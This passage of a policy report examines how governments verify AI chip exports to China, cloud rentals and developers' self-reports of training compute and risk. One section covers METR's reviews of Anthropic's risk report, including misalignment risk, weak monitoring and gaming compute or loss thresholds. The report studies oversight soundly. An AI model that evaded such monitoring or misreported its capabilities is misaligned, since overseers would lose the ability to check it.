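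BIS may grant the licence, and could require regular usage figures as a condition. Pandan could supply these from its billing system. If the customer asked for 3,000 more chips, or its robots seemed to need as much computing power as a large language model, Pandan could suspend the account the same day.

All of this depends on the customer being open about its parent. A less honest customer might rent 700 chips from each of five neoclouds and stay under the limit at all of them. Pandan would see only an ordinary medium-sized customer. Bank customers do the same when they split cash into deposits just below $10,000, the amount at which a bank must file a report. Banks call this structuring, and it is a crime, but catching it across several banks requires someone to see the accounts together.

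The customer could also go through a reseller. Many cloud companies sell capacity in bulk to resellers, which divide it up and sell it on. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000 for access to Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary. The same method works for much larger purchases. If a Singaporean software company rents all 3,000 chips and passes them on to the robot maker, Pandan's records will correctly list the software company as the customer but won't show who is using the chips. The rule covers indirect access, so Pandan must ask the software company about its customers, but it may get a false answer. Login addresses might reveal the robot maker, unless it hides them behind a virtual private network. The hours when the chips are in use wouldn't reveal it, because Singapore and Shenzhen are in the same time zone.

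A company can also move its headquarters. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. A provider would have to decide whether such a company had really left China, based on where its managers, engineers and investors are. A neocloud with 60 employees probably doesn't have people who can work this out, though a bank's compliance department might.

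### What competitors could learn

Rental records can be valuable even if they don't show what a customer is computing. A jump in a developer's rentals from 5,000 chips to 50,000 suggests that it has begun training its next model, and a fall three months later suggests that it has finished. Customers would reasonably want to know who sees these figures.

The three largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, develop AI models and also rent computing power to other developers, so they already hold their competitors' billing records. A duty to check customers would worsen this conflict of interest, because a provider that must determine what kind of job a customer is running has a legal reason to study data it might otherwise have ignored.

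One remedy is to keep compliance staff apart from the people who build models and forbid them to share what they learn, as investment banks do with their traders and advisers. Customers have to trust the provider to follow these rules, and outside auditors could check access logs for violations. Providers could also collect less data, since for most purposes a regulator needs only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours used. It could ask for details of the workload only when those figures looked wrong.

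### Foreign law and lost business

Pandan might be unable to answer BIS's questions even if it wanted to. Its contract may require confidentiality, and Singapore's privacy law protects the personal details of the customer's directors and staff. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so the Shenzhen parent could honestly cite that law when refusing to prove what it was doing. BIS could treat the refusal as a reason to deny the licence, which would be hard on an honest company but would not require anyone to break Chinese law.

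Singapore said it was reviewing the American rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, a lower status under US export rules or further licence requirements. The warning could persuade a government to police its data centres, but it could also annoy the officials whose help BIS needs to enter them.

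Strict providers will lose customers to lenient ones. A neocloud in Malaysia or Singapore must wait for a licence before it can buy chips, while a competitor elsewhere may not have to. In July 2026, for example, BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. The limit on Chinese customers should still apply to those data centres, but BIS would receive an application only if the exporter or operator decided it needed to file one. A Chinese company could also turn to a Chinese cloud provider that uses Huawei's chips, and the United States would then lose both the revenue and the records.

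The rule also covers only chips that leave the United States, so under this rule the robot maker could rent its 3,000 chips in Virginia without a licence. The 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to identify the robot maker there, but would not have applied to an independent Singaporean company like Pandan. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS cover both cases. It would also give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so the agency would no longer have to present a new customer as a transfer of hardware.

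### Putting the records together

Structuring is the hardest of these problems for providers to solve alone, because none of them can see the others' accounts. US law has partly addressed the same problem for banks since 2001 by protecting them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering with one another. Cloud companies could have similar protection, but competitors that exchanged customer names might use them to divide up the market. Providers could instead send a single office the name, ultimate parent and chip count of every customer renting more than, say, 200 H100s. The office would add up the chips rented by related customers and alert BIS when the total passed the limit. For example, it would count five related customers' rentals of 700 chips each as one rental of 3,500.

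BIS could run that office, or pay an independent body to do it if foreign providers would not send customer lists to an American agency. In either case, the reports would be only as accurate as the providers' information on who owned each customer, and resellers would have to file them too. BIS's January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China already requires exporters to list any intended remote users that are in China or a few other countries, or have an ultimate parent there, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations.

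## Licences for H200 sales to China that rest on the seller's certifications

The list of remote users is one of nine things an exporter must supply before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will seriously consider a licence to sell H200s to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips there in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these applications, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026. BIS now learns who wants the chips, and how many, before any ship. But most of its information about the buyers comes from the exporter, which wants to make the sale and gets much of that information from the buyers themselves.

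### A detour through the United States

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia's H200 has a processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips for data centres exceed them.

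The easier review covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from any other country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for Chinese buyers have to pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects its 25%.

Trump called the charge a fee, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. A tariff on imports avoids both bans. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the government imposed one under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies when a company imports these chips into the United States to re-export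 them. BIS manages both the Section 232 programme and the licences.

### Who could check each certification

| What the exporter certifies | Who could check it, and how | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's specifications are as stated and below the limits | An independent laboratory, by measuring sample chips | The laboratory should refuse its certificate, which stops the shipment |
| The sales will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them | BIS, from customers' order dates and TSMC's production plans | American customers wait longer, perhaps without knowing why |
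| China's total stays within half of what US customers have received of the same chip | BIS, from delivery records and customs data | China gets more than its share before BIS can refuse the next licence |
| No military or weapons use, and no barred party to the sale | Intelligence agencies, or inspectors if China admits them | The chips are probably beyond recovery |
| The buyer screens its own customers | An auditor, by testing the buyer's procedures | A barred company may rent the chips |
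| The list of remote users in China and seven other places is complete | An auditor, from billing records and login addresses | BIS has approved users it knows nothing about |
| A buyer that rents out chips will not pass trained models to undisclosed or barred users | Almost nobody except the buyer | The user can copy the model within hours |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | An inspector, by visiting | Someone may remove the chips |
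| A laboratory will test every shipment | BIS, which must receive the certificate before export | The exporter has shipped in breach of its licence |

The rule has no penalties of its own, but a false statement to BIS breaks the general export regulations, so an exporter could face the usual fines, or prosecution if it lied deliberately. BIS can also revoke the licence. These penalties are a serious threat to Nvidia and AMD but a much weaker one to a buyer in Beijing, which BIS can put on the Entity List but can't easily fine.

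A buyer that lies may therefore face few consequences, and the exporter may not discover the lie. For companies that rent out chips, the exporter must verify the buyer's compliance "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which can mean just asking the buyer. An exporter that repeats a convincing lie has still given BIS false information, but prosecutors would struggle to show that it did so wilfully.

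BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but doesn't say how often or who will do the work. An exporter can also qualify for the easier review by committing to submit its certification before the chips leave, so BIS may approve a sale before it has seen all the paperwork. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of work, or 17 minutes each. Such estimates cover little more than filling in a form, but they don't suggest that BIS expected extensive evidence.

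### The laboratory tests the chip, not the buyer

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no stake in any party to the sale. It picks its own sample from each batch. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time for any reason, and if it does, the exporter loses access to the easier review until it finds another laboratory. Mortlock and colleagues infer from the testing requirement that BIS had not been satisfied with exporters' own assurances in the past.

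The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, just as a server maker chooses and pays its auditor. This matters less for the laboratory than for the auditor, because BIS could have another laboratory repeat the measurements. The test would expose a faster chip sold as an H200. But few people doubted what an H200 can do. There was far more doubt about the buyer, whom no independent body has to examine.

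The supply certifications are harder to test. BIS did not specify what data would show that exports to China would not delay American orders. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS would approve no licences if it applied the rule in good faith, because American demand far outstripped supply. Her argument had some merit, because TSMC makes H200s and Blackwells on closely related processes, so wafers used for H200s for China could often have been used for newer chips for American customers. Nvidia could answer that memory or packaging limited its output, not wafers, and BIS would need detailed production plans to check this.

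Under the 50% limit, if Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to customers for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China. To apply the limit, Nvidia has to know where its American customers use their chips, which its published sales figures don't show.

### What BIS approved and what was delivered

On 19 December 2025, before the rule was in place, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Three days later, the senior Democrats on two congressional committees demanded licensing information under the Export Control Reform Act, the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks (2025) announced.

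Sales were slow to follow. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters reported that the government had cleared about ten buyers but that none had received any chips. By July BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified that "very few" chips had shipped.

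According to Shepardson and Freifeld, Kessler said that month that Congress had a confidential list of the applications. The public saw the figures only on 19 November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Act. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Mark (2026) reports in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* that the approvals covered 579,868 H200s and 300,000 AMD chips. To deliver them all within the 50% limit, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s for use in the United States, and AMD 600,000 MI325Xs.

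The approved chips' combined peak speed would match that of nearly a million H100s, or about half of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had warned in January that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

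Four of the approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they were approved to buy 272,000 chips. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips had gone to such companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But the chips had been approved but not delivered, and only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total, was on the list at the time. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026, according to 정's *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가* (2026). The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block a licence, so BIS could approve a sale to Tencent without breaking its own rule.

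The number of chips that reached China is still unclear. BIS's records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", but Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

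*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so these chips would count as already exported, and they would exceed the number of H200s that BIS had approved by May. Either BIS approved many more later and Nvidia shipped them quickly, or the figure is wrong.

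### The empty office of New Matrix

The companies BIS cleared included New Matrix, a Beijing firm that was to assemble H200s into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the firm's listed address was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include the company, and the property managers had no record of it. New Matrix was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records tied its owners to a private equity fund that the US government had blacklisted in 2024. Mills names the fund as Wise Road Capital. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

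A young company may register one address and work at another, so an empty office doesn't prove fraud. Ties to a listed fund don't make a company subject to the Entity List either, and BIS has suspended the rule that would cover firms at least half owned by listed parties. Nvidia may therefore have certified truthfully that no barred party was involved. Still, reporters found these warning signs by visiting a building and reading company records, and Nvidia or BIS could at least have read the records remotely.

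The form of the certifications may have made New Matrix easier to miss. The exporter has to describe the security and customer checks of the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the chips. An assembler that handles the chips on the way could be left out of both descriptions. The House committee says public reports have raised questions about diversion through New Matrix and two other companies on Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and Aivres Systems. It calls such firms "possible chip-smuggling fronts". No one has shown that any of the three diverted an H200. According to Mark, every application rated the risk of diversion "low".

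Responding to the committee's release, the Commerce Department said its January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The department did not explain in that response how BIS checked what applicants submitted, nor did it mention New Matrix. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said in January that he doubted the administration would "pick the right customers from the start". In November he called for public hearings with Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

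### A regulator with a share in the sale

If Nvidia delivered all $10 billion of H200s approved by July, a 25% tariff would bring in about $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials don't gain from it directly, but they work for an administration that has presented the revenue as a benefit of the policy. Trump said the sales would "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

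The timing of the payment makes the conflict worse. The government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States, before the buyer can break any promise. If BIS later finds that the buyer resold the chips to a military laboratory, the Treasury keeps the money but could lose revenue from the next sale. The government therefore has less reason to examine a licensed buyer closely.

*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, reports that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. This is some evidence of pressure to approve, but it does not establish that revenue was the reason. Kessler may have been carrying out a presidential decision or protecting a trade truce with Beijing. An agency that wanted only to raise money would also have been unlikely to approve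 just a quarter of the chips requested.

Other departments, which have no role in running the tariff, review the applications, and this offers some protection. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would add another check by requiring the administration to notify lawmakers before such exports, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The act is reportedly one of the three chip-export bills in the annual defence bill.

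### Does licensed trade reveal more than a ban?

The administration argues that controlled sales serve American interests better than refusing all sales. In a statement that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with the rule, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software remain dependent on an American supplier. Officials also say that the H200 is generations behind the best chips. According to its text, the rule will provide "additional transparency on the commodities being exported".

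The stronger argument for licensing is that it gives the government information. Smugglers don't apply for licences, but Nvidia did, and it told BIS which Chinese companies wanted chips, how many they wanted and who would assemble them. Congress could question New Matrix's role because Nvidia had named it. But BIS had those names when it approved the sales, so better information did not by itself lead to a better decision. The rule also doesn't require regular reports after delivery, when the buyer could start renting out the chips or moving them. BIS can make such reports a condition of a licence, but China restricts the visits needed to check them.

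Evidence of influence over China is harder to find. A supplier gains leverage when its customer fears losing the supply, but Beijing held back the imports itself. The licences also did not replace much of the illegal trade. If five companies received 10,000 H200s each, they would have 50,000 in total, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled into China in 2025. Licensed H200s might still draw buyers away from smugglers if Beijing allowed them in, but a company that wants Blackwells would have as much reason to smuggle as before.

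Regular location checks would strengthen the information argument, because BIS would not have to rely on the buyer's word after delivery. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't verify the identity of an H200.

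## AI developers' reports on their own training runs and risks

Some governments rely on AI developers to report how much computing power they used to train a model, how dangerous the model might be and what has gone wrong with it. The US government collected such reports for about a year. The European Union and California now require them, and New York will from January 2027.

### The US reporting order of 2023

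On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters. A developer had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, about five times outsiders' estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The developer had to describe its training plans and security, name whoever held the model's weights, and give the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

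Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory exceed 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Officials can check a cluster's location far more easily than the size of a training run, because a building that large is hard to hide. They would also have had reason to question a company that reported such a cluster but no large training run.

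Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The order required only reports, but critics still thought that using a wartime supply law to oversee commercial software was a stretch.

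BIS piloted a survey in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal law has replaced it. The government has not published the reports it received, so outsiders can't tell how accurate they were or whether anyone used them.

### What Europe, California and New York require

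Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations, or as soon as it knows the model will. The company can argue that its model is not unusually dangerous despite its size. Otherwise it must assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documents that include the training compute.

The Commission can check what a company reports by demanding documents. If they are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026.

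California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries fill a gap in the European rules, which mainly apply to models that a company puts on the market.

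| Law | Training compute threshold | What the developer reports | What an authority can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, risk assessments, serious incidents | Documents, the model and its source code |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published framework and model reports, summaries of internal risks, serious incidents within 15 days | No inspection power in the law, but the attorney general can sue over false statements |
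| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Similar to California, but with serious incidents within 72 hours | A new state office receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue |

The penalties are small for companies this large. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but the developer must keep the full version for five years.

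A state-commissioned study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), had recommended an approach of "trust but verify", but SB 53 provides little verification. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The law still requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but a company with a weak framework can comply while doing little about the risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

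### How to estimate training compute

All these laws depend on a number that the developer works out for itself. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters, or weights, on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1, for example, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published. This total is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

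Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had to notify the Commission.

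Chip time provides a second estimate. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. At full speed, its chips could have done 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. If the formula's answer is right, they ran at about 34% of their peak, which is plausible. If a developer rents its chips, a regulator could do the same check using the cloud provider's records.

Outsiders usually can't do either calculation for the leading American models, because the developers don't publish parameter or token counts. Outsiders have to guess these from a model's price and speed, and small errors in the guesses multiply. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on Anthropic's latest disclosure, he lowered his assumptions from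 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and from 120 training tokens per parameter to 60. With those numbers the formula gives about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of his original estimate and below the Californian threshold.

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which computing power to count. The Commission's guidelines include computing power used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 names the original training run and later modifications, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but not the generation of data. The same model could therefore have different totals under the two laws. The guidelines also accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is reasonable for most models but allows disputes over whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

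### Strong models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the disclosure that prompted Nesov's revision. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world. Public estimates had typically been too high. He argued that algorithms have improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run.

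Only Anthropic can see the records behind this statement, but the company had little to gain by understating its numbers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, notes that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, which would cover more of its own models. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest Claude models probably did exceed 10^26.

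Under SB 53, a developer that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations does not have to report anything to California, however capable its models are. Once it trains a larger model, it must publish a framework, but it still does not have to report on the release of its smaller models, even if one of them is its most capable.

Lowering the threshold would give regulators more reports to read. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to raise fixed thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. Regulators could read hundreds of reports on ordinary models and still miss a few exceptional ones that fall below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update thresholds regularly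 and use other measures alongside them.

Independent estimates won't fill the gap, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate of training compute, and many of those are the newest and strongest. The highest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's figures, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on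 loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing how it ends a training run, at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Self-reported results on a broad set of tests are more trustworthy, because to make a model look less capable on them, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

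Companies could also report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own division, along with measures of how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee that work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every computing job and publish totals. The obvious way to cheat is to record research as work for customers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand this kind of cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

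### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report can be used to test how well a developer assesses its own risks, because outsiders with access to unpublished evidence have reviewed parts of it. The 186-page report describes the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February.

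METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic's risk rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

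A rating based on a model's limits can go out of date quickly. According to 凤凰网, by November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186 on its capabilities index, compared with 179 for its best public model. The gap is larger than that between two successive versions of its Fable model earlier in the year.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them. But people who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every statement in it was true.

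In a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such thresholds are meant to trigger precautions, so a developer that is slow to recognise that a model has crossed one can formally comply with its framework and still act too late.

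METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully follow METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists what it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. Companies will probably want to keep more of an assessment secret when it deals more closely with how they build their models.

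### How Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team much the same access as its own risk staff have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

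Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This is a useful safeguard because a company that redacts too much risks public criticism from its evaluator.

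OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four assessors, OpenAI depends less on any one group's judgement. But an agreed scope may exclude problems that nobody foresaw when the agreement was signed, and a delay matters if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

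Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors have much more power than METR, because they work for a government agency and a bank can't choose them or send them away. METR is there because Anthropic invited it. But the arrangement gives the public more information than bank supervision does, because METR publishes its conclusions, while bank inspectors' findings are normally confidential.

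Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's expectations of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially. METR seems to meet these expectations. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic also names as an evaluator, meets them less clearly because it has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

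Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that good assessments need expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Two teams with the same access could reach different conclusions if they ran different tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. Under such a scale, developers would have to distinguish a two-week review from the work of a permanent team of inspectors.

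### Amodei's case for mandatory access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to turn these voluntary arrangements into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access inside the leading developers. The government could block risky training runs. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

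The argument for compulsion begins with a weakness Amodei admits in his own company's reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his September essay, in which he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator reduces this problem, but a company under commercial pressure could end the evaluator's access or never grant it. A company that refuses also saves time. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

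Some promises also can't be checked from outside the company. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The public doesn't know when Anthropic finishes training a model, so it can't tell whether the company has waited, but evaluators with access to the company's internal logs could.

The industry's critics suspect other motives. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Smaller companies may struggle to afford hosting inspectors, which a company with billions in revenue can do easily. A power to block training runs could also protect whichever company is ahead when that power takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,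 points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture before. Parts of his plan don't fit that accusation well. He wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas an industry seeking protection would normally want one lenient national rule. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described by Quartz (2026), would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise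 them for repeated violations. Such fines would cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's $1 million.

Congress could spare smaller developers by keeping a revenue threshold like California's. The charge of regulatory capture is more persuasive about who does the inspecting. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms, and a law that only made this compulsory would leave the assessors with the same conflict of interest as any auditor hired by the company it audits. The companies would have less opportunity to shape the results if a public body assigned the evaluators, set their scope and decided disputes over redactions. That body would need staff who understood the evidence, and most people with that expertise work for the developers or for the few organisations that already have access to them.

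## Proposals to verify an international AI agreement with company data

American and European laws can require an AI developer to report to its own regulators. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would also want evidence about the other's companies. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states could verify one. Their proposals rely on many of the same companies as export controls do, because those companies make, sell and run AI chips.

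### What states would have to check

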